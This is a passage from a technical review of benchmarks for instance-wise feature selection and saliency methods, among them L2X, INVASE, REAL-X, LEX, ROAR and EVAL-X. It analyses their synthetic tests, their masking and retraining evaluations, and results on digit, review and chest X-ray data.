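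Chen, Song and colleagues trained a network on each problem and explained it with L2X, saliency, input times gradient, LIME, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the output with the output at a reference input and passes the difference back through the network to the features. The researchers gave L2X the number of relevant features. For each of 10,000 inputs, they ranked the ten features and took the median rank of the relevant ones. With five relevant features, a perfect ranking has a median rank of 3.

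L2X did best on the additive and switch problems. On XOR it tied for first with DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP, and on the orange skin problem every method came close to the optimum. Chen, Song and colleagues add that L2X and LIME had "the most stable performance across samples" on orange skin, which means that the median rank varied little from one input to the next. They did not perturb the inputs or repeat the training, so the phrase does not refer to input stability or retraining stability.

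The median rank is also insensitive to a single badly ranked feature. Suppose an explanation in the switch problem ranks the four active features first to fourth and the switch last. The relevant features then have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking. L2X could therefore have ranked the switch last for every input without worsening its median rank.

The paper contradicts itself about the switch. It first pairs the curve centred on $+3$ with $x_2$ to $x_5$, and later pairs those features with the curve centred on $-3$. This is probably a slip in the text, because if the scoring had swapped the two groups, a perfect explanation would have had a median rank of at least 7, and someone would surely have noticed. Anyone rebuilding the dataset still has to choose one version.

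The additive problem has a different weakness. As printed, its sine term ranges from $-100$ to $+100$, while the other three terms add up to about 3.2 on average. The sine term exceeds that in magnitude for about 98% of inputs, so $x_1$ alone nearly always determines the class. A method that reported $x_1$ and three random features would lose almost no information about the label, yet it would score poorly for missing most of the relevant features.

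Saliency is at a disadvantage on XOR for a similar reason. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so when $x_2$ is close to zero, the saliency of $x_1$ nearly vanishes. At least one of the two features lies within 0.1 of zero for about 15% of inputs. The other feature's low saliency is accurate for these inputs, since a small change to that feature would hardly affect the log-odds, but both features are relevant under the generating rule.

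### Better predictions without the switch

Yoon and colleagues reported in 2019 that INVASE significantly outperformed existing methods on a mixture of synthetic and real data. Two years later Jethani and colleagues ran INVASE and L2X on three problems designed to show whether a method finds the switch. There are eleven standard normal features, and the sign of $x_{11}$ decides which rule applies:

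- S1 uses the XOR rule on $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, and otherwise the orange-skin rule on $x_3$ to $x_6$.
- S2 uses the XOR rule or a gentler additive rule on $x_7$ to $x_{10}$.
- S3 uses the orange-skin rule or the gentler additive rule.

Counting the switch, each input has three or five relevant features in S1 and S2, and always five in S3. Each problem had 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs. Jethani and colleagues tested INVASE, L2X, REAL-X and a control called BASE-X. BASE-X uses the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together, so any difference between their results must come from how the predictor is trained.

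These are the results for S1. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve of each method's own predictor.

| Method | AUROC | Switch selected | True positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 0.803 | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% |
| BASE-X | 0.799 | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% |
| REAL-X | 0.782 | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% |
| L2X | 0.752 | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% |

INVASE made the best predictions but left the switch out of 59% of its explanations. REAL-X always selected the switch, though it predicted slightly worse. Since BASE-X behaved like INVASE, REAL-X recovers the relevant features better because its predictor is trained on random masks, not because its optimiser is better.

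L2X selected four of the eleven features for each input on S1. It included the switch less often than the 36% expected from picking four at random. Selecting a fixed number of features made some errors unavoidable, but this explains only part of L2X's poor recovery, because a perfect selector of four features would still average a true positive rate of 90% and a false discovery rate of 12.5%.

S3 allows a closer look, because every input has exactly five relevant features. INVASE's true positive rate of 86.3% means that it found 4.3 of the five on average. Subtracting how often it found the switch gives its success with the other four:

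| Method on S3 | AUROC | Switch selected | Other four selected | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 0.886 | 37.6% | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| BASE-X | 0.886 | 27.2% | 97.6% | 1.1% |
| REAL-X | 0.875 | 100% | 91.9% | 2.6% |
| L2X | 0.852 | 61.5% | 85.9% | 19.0% |

INVASE recovers the ordinary features better than REAL-X does, and almost everything it misses is the switch, which determines which formula applies to an input. INVASE is the better choice on this problem for listing the quantities that enter the final formula, but it usually doesn't show why that formula applied to a particular input.

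L2X found the switch more often here because it selected five features, so it could include the switch as well as all four active features. Still, 19% of the features it selected were irrelevant, because it sometimes chose them in place of the switch or active features.

Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-X's false discoveries on S1 to its predictor, which has to handle random selections of features. The penalty probably matters too. They chose the setting with the highest accuracy for each method, so on S1 REAL-X had a penalty of 0.05 per feature, the lowest they tried, while INVASE had a penalty of 0.2. On S3, where REAL-X's penalty was 0.1, its false discovery rate was only 2.6%.

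A practitioner who doesn't know the relevant features would also choose settings by accuracy. This doesn't prevent INVASE from leaving out the switch, since the omission doesn't hurt the accuracy of a predictor that trains on the selector's own masks.

### Filling in what the mask hides

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all hide a feature by replacing it with a constant. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, argue that this choice causes much of the trouble. Their framework, LEX, treats the three methods as versions of one statistical model whose parts, such as the penalty on selected features and the way of filling in hidden ones, can be changed one at a time.

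The alternative they favour is multiple imputation. It draws plausible values for the hidden features, runs the predictor on the completed input, and averages the predictions over many draws:

$$p(y\mid x,s)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\right].$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a completed input that agrees with $x$ on the features that the mask $s$ leaves visible. Ideally, the hidden features are drawn from their true distribution given the visible ones.

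If the mask in the three-coin example shows only $x_1=+1$, there are four equally likely ways to fill in $x_2$ and $x_3$. Under the coin rule, $y$ is $+1$ for both completions with $x_3=-1$ and for one of the two with $x_3=+1$, so the averaged probability is 3/4. The predictor doesn't receive the mask, and a completed input looks like any other, so the predictor has no information about which coin the selector chose to show. The averaged probability rises to 1 if the selector also shows $x_3=-1$.

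Senetaire and colleagues tested this on five fresh copies each of S1, S2 and S3. They fixed the number of selected features at each value from two to nine, so that no method could gain by selecting more than another. On S3, multiple imputation recovered the relevant features better than filling with zeros once the number selected was close to the true five. This was true whether or not the zero-filling method had a predictor trained on random masks, as REAL-X does. On S1 the advantage appeared only as the number approached five, and on S2 the results varied more between copies. Multiple imputation selected the switch as soon as the number of features was large enough to include it.

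These problems suit multiple imputation unusually well. The features are independent, so drawing the hidden ones from a standard normal distribution is exactly right whatever values the visible ones take. Photographs or patient records require a trained generative model to fill in the gaps, and its errors will affect the explanations.

The same experiments included SENN, a self-explaining network that predicts with a weighted sum of the features, where the weights depend on the input. SENN recovered the relevant features less accurately than all the LEX versions. Its explanations can miss the switch feature $x_{11}$, much as INVASE's do, because $x_{11}$ can change the weights of the other features without having a large weight itself.

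The results of filling with a constant depended heavily on the constant. On S3, with five selected features, Senetaire and colleagues tried values from $-10$ to 9, and recovery and accuracy dropped drastically outside the range from $-1$ to 1. This is awkward for the theory behind REAL-X, which requires a marker that no real feature can equal. With such a marker, the best predictor has jumps, which neural networks approximate poorly. REAL-X's own experiments used zero as the constant.

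Senetaire and colleagues also swapped the gradient estimators of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X on a set of images, keeping everything else the same. The predictions and selected features were similar. The researchers report that INVASE's inventors conceded during peer review that its baseline network hadn't improved their results. The noise in INVASE's training therefore seems to affect the quality of its explanations less than what the predictor receives in place of a hidden feature.

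### Digits beside clothes

That experiment used Switching Panels MNIST, a dataset in which the relevant features are partly known. Each image shows a handwritten digit beside a garment, in random order, and the label is the digit. Nobody knows exactly which of the digit's pixels a classifier needs, but it needs none from the garment's panel, so selecting any pixel there is an error. A digit covers 19% of its panel on average, so Senetaire and colleagues expected about 10% of the whole image to be enough.

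When the selector could show about that share, multiple imputation selected fewer pixels in the wrong panel than the zero-filling used by L2X and INVASE or the method used by REAL-X. It also did better than LIME, SHAP and FastSHAP, which trains a network to output Shapley scores. In their original configurations, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X were just as accurate when they selected fewer pixels, which suggests that their masks encoded the digit.

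The masks themselves are stronger evidence. Senetaire and colleagues trained selectors with the kind of predictor REAL-X uses, let them select 5% of the pixels, and varied the constant. With a constant of $-1$, the selected pixels formed the correct digit in both panels, including the one with the garment. With 1 or 3, they seemed to trace the negative of the digit. The predictor had trained only on random masks, so it had never learned a code. But a mask in the shape of a two apparently looks enough like a two for the predictor to classify it, and the selector learned to exploit this. In theory, training on random masks prevents encoding, but this assumes that the predictor is perfect for every mask, and a 1,568-pixel image has far too many masks for that.

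No single constant worked well on every dataset. Zero was the best constant on S1, S2 and S3, but it did poorly on these images even though it is close to the average pixel value. The best constant for the images was 3, which is outside the range of real pixel values. The masks from multiple imputation depended less on which generative model filled in the missing values.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a similar test for gradients in 2021, called BlockMNIST. Each image has a digit in one half and an uninformative patch in the other, and the digit can be in either half. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted the patch as well as the digit. When the digit was in the same half of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This is plausibly because a network that must recognise digits in both halves stays sensitive to both. A pixel in the patch can then have a large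 gradient because it would matter in a different image.

Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input had much less of this problem, or none. So the problem comes partly from the trained network, not only from using its gradient as an explanation. But a user looking at a saliency map from an ordinary classifier cannot tell that half of the highlighted area is irrelevant to the image being classified.

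### Two relevant features among thousands

All of these tests had enough data for the networks to learn the task. In 2023, Passemiers and colleagues studied the case where data are scarce and most features are noise, as in genetics. They gave every method 1,000 inputs and increased the number of features from 2 to 2,048, only a few of which were relevant.

In the RING problem, an input is positive if its first two features place it on a ring. In XOR, an input is positive if those features place it in one of two opposite quarters of a square. RING+XOR combines the two rules on four features, and RING+XOR+SUM adds a noisy sum of two more. The relevant features are the same for every input, so each method needs only one global ranking. A method's score is the share of the $p$ relevant features that appear in the top $p$ of its ranking.

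The results below are averages over all numbers of features. The first row is the expected score of a random ranking.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Saliency | 25.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.2% | 53.0% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 19.7% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 25.8% |
| CancelOut (softmax) | 14.4% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 30.0% |
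| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 21.2% | 67.4% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |

A random ranking of $m$ features puts each of the two relevant ones in the top two with probability $2/m$. This probability is 100% for two features and 50% for four, and it averages 18% over the eleven values of $m$ that Passemiers and colleagues used for RING. The gradient methods are therefore not far above chance on that problem.

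Saliency and integrated gradients are also practically tied on RING. Six rounds of cross-validation at eleven sizes, with two relevant features each, give 132 possible hits, of which saliency got 34 (25.8%) and integrated gradients got 32 (24.2%). All ten attribution methods in the benchmark scored between 23.5% and 26.5% on RING, so the RING results are no reason to prefer one over another.

The likely explanation is that the neural networks had learned little. With more than 32 features, their predictions on RING were close to chance. An explanation of a network that has learned nothing useful should not single out the relevant features, because the network isn't using them. Passemiers and colleagues also point out that if a model relies on irrelevant features, a method that interprets the model has to give those features importance.

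The XOR results support this reading. The networks did better on XOR, and saliency's average of 53.8% is almost exactly what it would score if it found both features at the six smallest sizes, up to 64 features, and neither at larger sizes. Most methods did collapse from 128 features on. LassoNet, a neural network with a built-in penalty on the number of features, kept predicting well up to 512 features. Its score of 81.8% is what it would get by finding both features at those nine sizes and neither at the other two. Both methods seem to find the relevant features at roughly the sizes where their models predict well.

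The random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees, found both relevant features in RING even among 2,048 features, but on XOR it did no better than the gradient methods. This is because a tree splits the data on one feature at a time. In RING each relevant feature is somewhat informative about the class by itself, but in XOR a split on either one leaves the proportions of the classes unchanged, so splitting on it first doesn't help separate them. mRMR, a statistical filter that favours features that are informative about the class and don't duplicate each other, had the same problem, scoring 100% on RING but 12.5% on XOR, which is below chance.

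The learned masks in this benchmark choose one set of features for the whole dataset. The Concrete autoencoder, which uses the same kind of smoothed sampling as L2X, performed about as well as a random ranking on every problem. CancelOut multiplies each feature by a learned weight. Its two versions differ in how they compute and penalise those weights, and on XOR one scored 67% and the other 22%. Because two versions of one method differ this much, the benchmark is weak evidence about masks in general, and it didn't include L2X or INVASE.

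A fifth dataset has a more realistic structure, in which seven features cause the label and many others only correlate with it. On average, saliency and integrated gradients each placed one of the seven causes in the top seven. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley scores for trees, did best and placed two. This is unsurprising, since a correlated feature can be as useful for prediction as a cause, and none of these methods uses any other information.

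Passemiers and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores improves recovery of the relevant features. They trained each network ten times on random samples of the training data, averaged the ten sets of scores, and compared recovery with that from a single network. They conclude that this resampling, called bootstrapping, influences the quality of the scores. They did not report how much the ten rankings disagreed, so the experiment does not directly measure stability under retraining.

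In the journal version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) repeated their main conclusion that neural-network selection and saliency methods are still far from reliable for finding a few interacting features among many irrelevant ones. This is a sound warning for a geneticist with 1,000 samples. It doesn't show that saliency is inaccurate for a network that has learned its task, because the benchmark mostly couldn't test that.

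### What a known answer leaves out

The RING results show the main difficulty with synthetic tests, which is that a low score can mean either that the method explained the model wrongly or that the model never learned the rule. To address this, Chen, Song and colleagues inferred from their network's error rate that it had learned the important features. That is reasonable, but a low error rate is weak evidence. In the additive problem, a network could ignore three of the four relevant features and still classify nearly every input as well as possible.

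Except for the one with causes and correlates, the tabular problems above are also easier than real ones because their features are independent. In hospital records, many measurements are correlated, which makes it harder to define the relevant features. If a laboratory value were entered twice, for example, whoever scored the explanations would have to decide whether to count one copy or both as relevant.

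L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and LEX each did best in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. REAL-X led on S1, S2 and S3 in 2021, but two years later a version of it trailed LEX on the same three problems, under different rules for how many features a method could select. This doesn't suggest bad faith, since people build methods to solve the problems they then test, but it does make failures more informative than wins. INVASE missed the switch most of the time even with eleven features and 10,000 examples, which is about as easy as the task gets.

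A method that does well on an easy problem may not do well on a harder one. INVASE had false discovery rates between 1.1% and 3.1% on the three problems with eleven features, but when Jethani and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits, it selected largely the same pixels regardless of the digit.

With real images, researchers often have to guess which features are relevant. Senetaire and colleagues trained selectors on photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was smiling, and counted a selection as correct if it fell in a box around the mouth. On this test, multiple imputation did no better than imputing a constant. But a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, which a classifier could use. A pixel selected at the corner of an eye counts as an error, although the data cannot establish whether that pixel is irrelevant.

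## Experiments that hide features and measure the prediction

When nobody knows the relevant features, an experimenter can test a method by hiding part of the input and measuring the prediction. If the method has found the features that matter, a network should predict well from those features alone and badly from the rest. The experimenter has to choose which network makes the prediction, and each choice introduces its own kind of error. Post-hoc accuracy uses the original network, ROAR trains a new one on inputs with the same features missing, and EVAL-X trains one on randomly masked inputs.

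### Ten words from a film review

In 2018 Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on real data by measuring post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original network makes the same prediction after everything outside the mask is set to zero. They also asked people to classify some masked reviews.

| Explained network | What L2X shows | Network agrees with itself | People agree with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
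| Film reviews, word by word | 10 words out of 400 | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, sentence by sentence | 1 sentence out of 15 | about 85% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 patches out of 49 | 95.8% | not tested |

The average review has 231 words, so ten words are about 4% of it. The four patches cover 64 of an image's 784 pixels. Such small selections reproduce an impressive share of the predictions, but Chen, Song and colleagues give no post-hoc scores for other methods or for randomly chosen words. With two classes, guessing gives about 50%, and ten random words might score well above that.

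The human judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who inferred the reviewer's opinion from the ten words. Several people judged each of the 500 reviews. Chen, Song and colleagues point out that the 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% an earlier paper found for people given the full review, but I wouldn't make much of this comparison.

The 1.1-point gap is smaller than the sampling error for 500 reviews, about 1.6 points. The 84.4% figure also excludes every review whose ten words seemed neutral.

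Agreement between people and the network is also limited evidence that the selected words explain the network's decision, because the selector receives the whole review. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, and the network classifies it as positive. L2X can select ten words of praise, which both the network and a human judge will classify as positive, even if the network's original decision depended on something else in the review.

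### What the original network does with a masked input

Post-hoc accuracy offers some protection against encoding because the original network never trained with the selector, so it can't have learned an arbitrary code from it. In the coin example, suppose the classifier uses the original smooth formula and hidden coins are set to zero. The mask that shows $x_1$ when $y=+1$ and $x_2$ when $y=-1$ then scores only 75%, although a predictor trained with that selector would always be right. L2X's 95.8% on the digits therefore can't come from a code that only its own predictor can decode. But a mask that shows only the active coin scores 100%, so post-hoc accuracy doesn't detect that the switch is missing.

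The weakness of post-hoc accuracy is that the original network was never trained on masked inputs. Suppose we add $2(1-x_2^2)$ to the coin formula. The new term is zero whenever $x_2$ is $-1$ or $+1$, so the classifier is still right for every real input. But when the mask hides $x_2$, the term adds 2 to the output, and the classifier predicts $+1$ whatever the other coins are. The correct explanation, $x_3$ and the active coin, now has a post-hoc accuracy of 75%. Showing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every input also scores 75%, if we count a tied output as a guess.

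In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right for 76.7% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same type of network from scratch on photographs altered this way, and it reached 63.5%. So the altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because they looked unlike its training data.

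The film-review network may have handled masking better, since Chen, Song and colleagues padded short reviews to 400 words, so its training data probably included blank positions. In the digit images, black is coded as zero, so a hidden patch is identical to an empty one. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, but showing the network one of these gaps doesn't change its input. Hiding the left-hand strokes of an 8 makes it look like a 3. When the network recognises a masked 3, the black filling may therefore contribute as much as the four patches.

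### A causal selector on the same test

Post-hoc accuracy is still in use. Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, used it to compare a new selector with L2X, INVASE, saliency and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from an inner layer of the network into a coarse map. The tests used pairs of classes from three image collections. These are some of the results, with patches of 4 × 4 pixels:

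| Method | 3s and 8s, 4 patches | 3s and 8s, 8 patches | T-shirts and ankle boots, 4 patches | Birds and trucks, 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's selector | 95.1% | 98.4% | 91.4% | 60.8% |
| INVASE | 94.5% | 98.2% | 90.2% | 58.2% |
| L2X | 94.0% | 97.9% | 88.7% | 51.3% |
| Saliency | 86.6% | 95.6% | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 80.2% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 57.6% |

L2X's 94.0% with four patches is close to the 95.8% from 2018, so the 2018 result seems to hold up. The learned masks also do much better than the gradient methods when only four patches are visible. On the digits, saliency is within three points of the learned masks with eight patches.

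The ranking of the three selectors is less informative. Tan's selector trains by running masked images through the explained network itself, whereas L2X trains a substitute network. Tan's selector can therefore adapt to how the explained network reacts to blanked-out patches, which can raise its post-hoc accuracy. With four patches on the digits, Tan's selector leads INVASE by 0.6 points, about one standard deviation over five runs, and Tan tests significance only against L2X.

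The explained network is 94% accurate on images of birds and trucks, but when it is given only the fifth of the pixels that a method selects, its prediction matches its full-image prediction at most 61% of the time, whichever method is used. Given what Hooker and colleagues found, this is probably in large part because masked images look unlike the images the network was trained on. L2X's score on this task also had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs.

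Tan argues that L2X and INVASE can select features that merely correlate with the output, and that the new selector finds those that cause it. It maximises

$$I(X_S;\,Y\mid X_{\bar S}),$$

the information that the selected features $X_S$ add about the output $Y$ once the hidden features $X_{\bar S}$ are known. Tan proves that this equals the effect of an intervention in the causal graph that the paper assumes. But consider the model $3u+3v+2w$ from earlier, where $u$ and $v$ are copies of one laboratory value. Neither copy adds any information once the other is known, so a selector limited to one feature would always choose $w$. Changing $u$ by itself would alter the output more than changing $w$ would, which makes this an odd measure of causal strength when features are correlated. High post-hoc accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

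### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate missing information from unfamiliar inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

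The faster accuracy falls as the top-ranked features are removed, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues first checked this test on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve useless ones first. Without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone.

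They then tested 18 ranking methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). For comparison, they included a random ranking and an edge-detection filter, neither of which uses the classifier. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a good ranking should keep accuracy high.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
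|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% | 37.2% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% | 44.8% |
| Gradients | 56.1% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% | 64.6% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 8.3% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% | 55.0% |

With complete photographs, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food 101. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients from noisy copies of a photograph before averaging them, and VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients instead. The last three rows all start from plain gradients.

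Removing the top 90% of pixels according to gradients or integrated gradients reduced accuracy less than removing 90% at random. The same was true on ImageNet, where accuracy was 63.5% with random removal, 66.8% with gradients and 68.2% with integrated gradients, but 11.1% with squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues conclude that gradients and integrated gradients are no better than random guessing at finding the important pixels.

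That conclusion doesn't apply to saliency as defined here, because Hooker and colleagues ranked the gradients with their signs. A pixel with a large negative gradient then comes last, although changing it would affect the output as much as changing one with a large positive gradient. The coin input $(-1,1,-1)$ belongs to class $-1$, and the gradients of the score for that class are $(-1,0,-1)$. A signed ranking puts $x_2$ first, although it is the only coin that doesn't matter. In their supplement, they squared the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values. Gradients and integrated gradients then did slightly better than random instead of worse, though this is still a poor result.

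The signs also help explain the last column. Removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels. For SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, a network trained on the lowest tenth reaches 65.0% accuracy, and one trained on the highest tenth reaches 64.6%. Both are more than 25 points above a network trained on a random tenth. A signed ranking puts the gradients that are largest in magnitude at the two ends, so the pixels at both ends may well be informative.

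Keeping only a few pixels is closer to the purpose of instance-wise feature selection, and it reverses the order of the methods. Models predict better from the top tenth of pixels ranked by plain SmoothGrad or integrated gradients than from the top tenth ranked by squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues consider this test less useful because the methods' scores are closer together. But it should matter more to a user who wants a short, sufficient list of features than how far accuracy falls when 90% of the pixels are removed.

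### What a retrained network can learn from the gaps

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it allows encoding again. The new network trains on images altered by the method under test, so it can learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels. If a method ranks pixels so well that it removes exactly the strokes of every handwritten digit, each 2 contains a grey hole in the shape of a 2, and a retrained network can identify the digit from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives an excellent ranking a bad score.

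The coins show how far the score can move. Suppose we remove one coin from each input by setting it to zero, its average value, and train a new network:

| Coin removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| the active coin | 50% |
| a random coin | 75% |
| x1 when y = +1, x2 when y = -1 | 100% |

In the last row, the position of the zero reveals the class. This ranking would score worse than random on ROAR, although it removes the active coin from half of the inputs. The first row gets the best possible score even though the method did not need to identify the switch.

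A large drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence than a small one. When accuracy falls to 12%, even a network trained on the altered images can't identify the class from the remaining pixels or the gaps. When accuracy hardly changes, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, the gaps may have encoded the class, or other pixels may have carried the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility and test several levels of removal partly for this reason. They also acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the method explained. If the original model uses only one of two identical features, a method may correctly rank that feature first, but removing it will cause no drop because the retrained network can use the other.

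Overlapping information also favours maps that highlight whole regions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so if a ranking removes scattered pixels rather than whole regions, the pixels left around them still provide similar information. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects. Two later papers repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), integrated gradients again did poorly, while Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients didn't lower accuracy until 70% of them were gone.

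The 2021 paper also tested the effect of smoothness by blurring the maps from its own method, InputIBA. The original maps scored slightly below Grad-CAM's, and the blurred maps scored about the same as Grad-CAM's. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so at least part of Grad-CAM's advantage probably came from the effect of smoothness on the test score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related measure called ROAD. Researchers have still kept using ROAR, and the paper lists examples up to 2025.

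These later results weaken ROAR as a way of ranking explanation methods, including its result for integrated gradients. They don't affect the finding that a network retrained on photographs with 90% of their pixels removed at random can still classify most of them correctly, because that experiment uses no explanation method and the positions of randomly removed pixels carry no information about the image.

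### EVAL-X on eleven features

In 2021 Jethani and colleagues used EVAL-X to score the masks from their three synthetic problems. The table gives the accuracy of each method's own predictor, followed by EVAL-X's accuracy on the same masks.

| Method | S1, own | S1, EVAL-X | S2, own | S2, EVAL-X | S3, own | S3, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 71.3% | 66.8% | 71.4% | 69.2% | 80.6% | 78.8% |
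| BASE-X | 71.0% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| REAL-X | 70.1% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| L2X | 67.1% | 68.4% | 70.5% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 76.9% |

INVASE and BASE-X, which train their two networks together, lose 1.8 to 4.5 points under EVAL-X. REAL-X loses at most 1.5 points and has the highest EVAL-X score on all three problems, as the theory predicts.

The differences in EVAL-X accuracy are small, though, given how much the explanations differ. On S1, REAL-X always selected the switch and L2X selected it for only 24% of inputs, but their accuracies are 68.6% and 68.4%. On S3, INVASE missed the switch for most inputs, yet its accuracy was within half a point of REAL-X's. With 10,000 test inputs, the sampling error of each score is about 0.4 points. The area under the ROC curve separates the methods somewhat better on S1, at 0.774 for REAL-X and about 0.74 for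 L2X and INVASE. On real data, where it isn't possible to count how often a method selects the switch, a good EVAL-X accuracy is weak evidence that the explanation includes it.

### One pixel and 96% accuracy

EVAL-X produced much larger differences on handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues trained each method to classify all ten MNIST digits. A network given every pixel was right 97.8% of the time.

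| Method | Setting | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | penalty 5 | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | penalty 10 | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | penalty 10 | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's predictor identified the digit correctly in 96% of the images when given a single pixel of each. The evaluator scored 11.4% on the same masks, which is the accuracy of labeling every test image a 1, the most common digit.

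This looks very different from L2X's 95.8% on 3s and 8s, but the two experiments had little in common. Chen, Song and colleagues let L2X show 64 pixels, tested it on distinguishing two digits, and scored it with the original network. Jethani and colleagues let it show one pixel because they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the accuracy of the method's own predictor within 5% of the full network's. They tried 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels for L2X, and one pixel was enough to meet this criterion.

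A rule like this favours encoding, since a code keeps the predictor accurate however few pixels the selector may show. It led to the setting where encoding could help L2X most and a real explanation was almost impossible. The 11.4% is therefore little evidence of how L2X performs with 50 or 100 pixels. Still, Jethani and colleagues used a natural rule for a practitioner who wants short explanations, and anyone who followed it would have ended up with the same useless masks.

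Another weakness is that the evaluator, EVAL-X, was trained on random masks that show about half of the pixels. If it trained for as long as the other networks, with 500 passes through 60,000 images, it received 30 million masks, and the sparsest probably showed more than 300 pixels. EVAL-X therefore had to extrapolate to masks that show one pixel, or even a hundred, and its errors on them count against the method that produced them.

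INVASE's result suggests that these errors can be large. Its masks were much the same for every digit, and a mask that never changes can't encode anything, but INVASE's own predictor scored 93.1%. An ideal evaluator would have scored at least as high on the same pixels, but EVAL-X scored 50.3%. Small differences between the masks may have carried some of the information. Otherwise, the gap of 43 points reflects EVAL-X's lack of training on such masks, so it doesn't prove that INVASE encoded the digit.

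REAL-X has an advantage in this test because its predictor, like the evaluator, trains on random masks, and its selector learns to choose pixels that such a predictor can predict well from. Its penalty per pixel was also half that of INVASE and BASE-X, so it may have shown more pixels. It still lost 7 points. Ideal networks would have no loss, so its selector had probably learned to exploit peculiarities of its own predictor, as in the later experiment where masks took the shape of the digit.

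These problems with EVAL-X don't affect the conclusion that L2X encoded the digit, which doesn't depend on EVAL-X. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. There is similar evidence for BASE-X, which sometimes showed few pixels or none for a 1 or a 7. If a predictor recognises a digit when no pixels are shown, it must be using the mask itself. The problems do mean that EVAL-X scores aren't a reliable measure of how much each method encodes, particularly for INVASE.

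### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. The methods selected blocks of pixels, and the same 5% rule determined the settings. A network given the complete image was 78.0% accurate, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.887.

| Method | Own accuracy | EVAL-X accuracy | Own AUROC | EVAL-X AUROC | Radiologists' mean rank |
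|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.838 | 0.777 | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.818 | 0.595 | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.819 | 0.548 | 2.85 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.848 | 0.581 | 3.57 |

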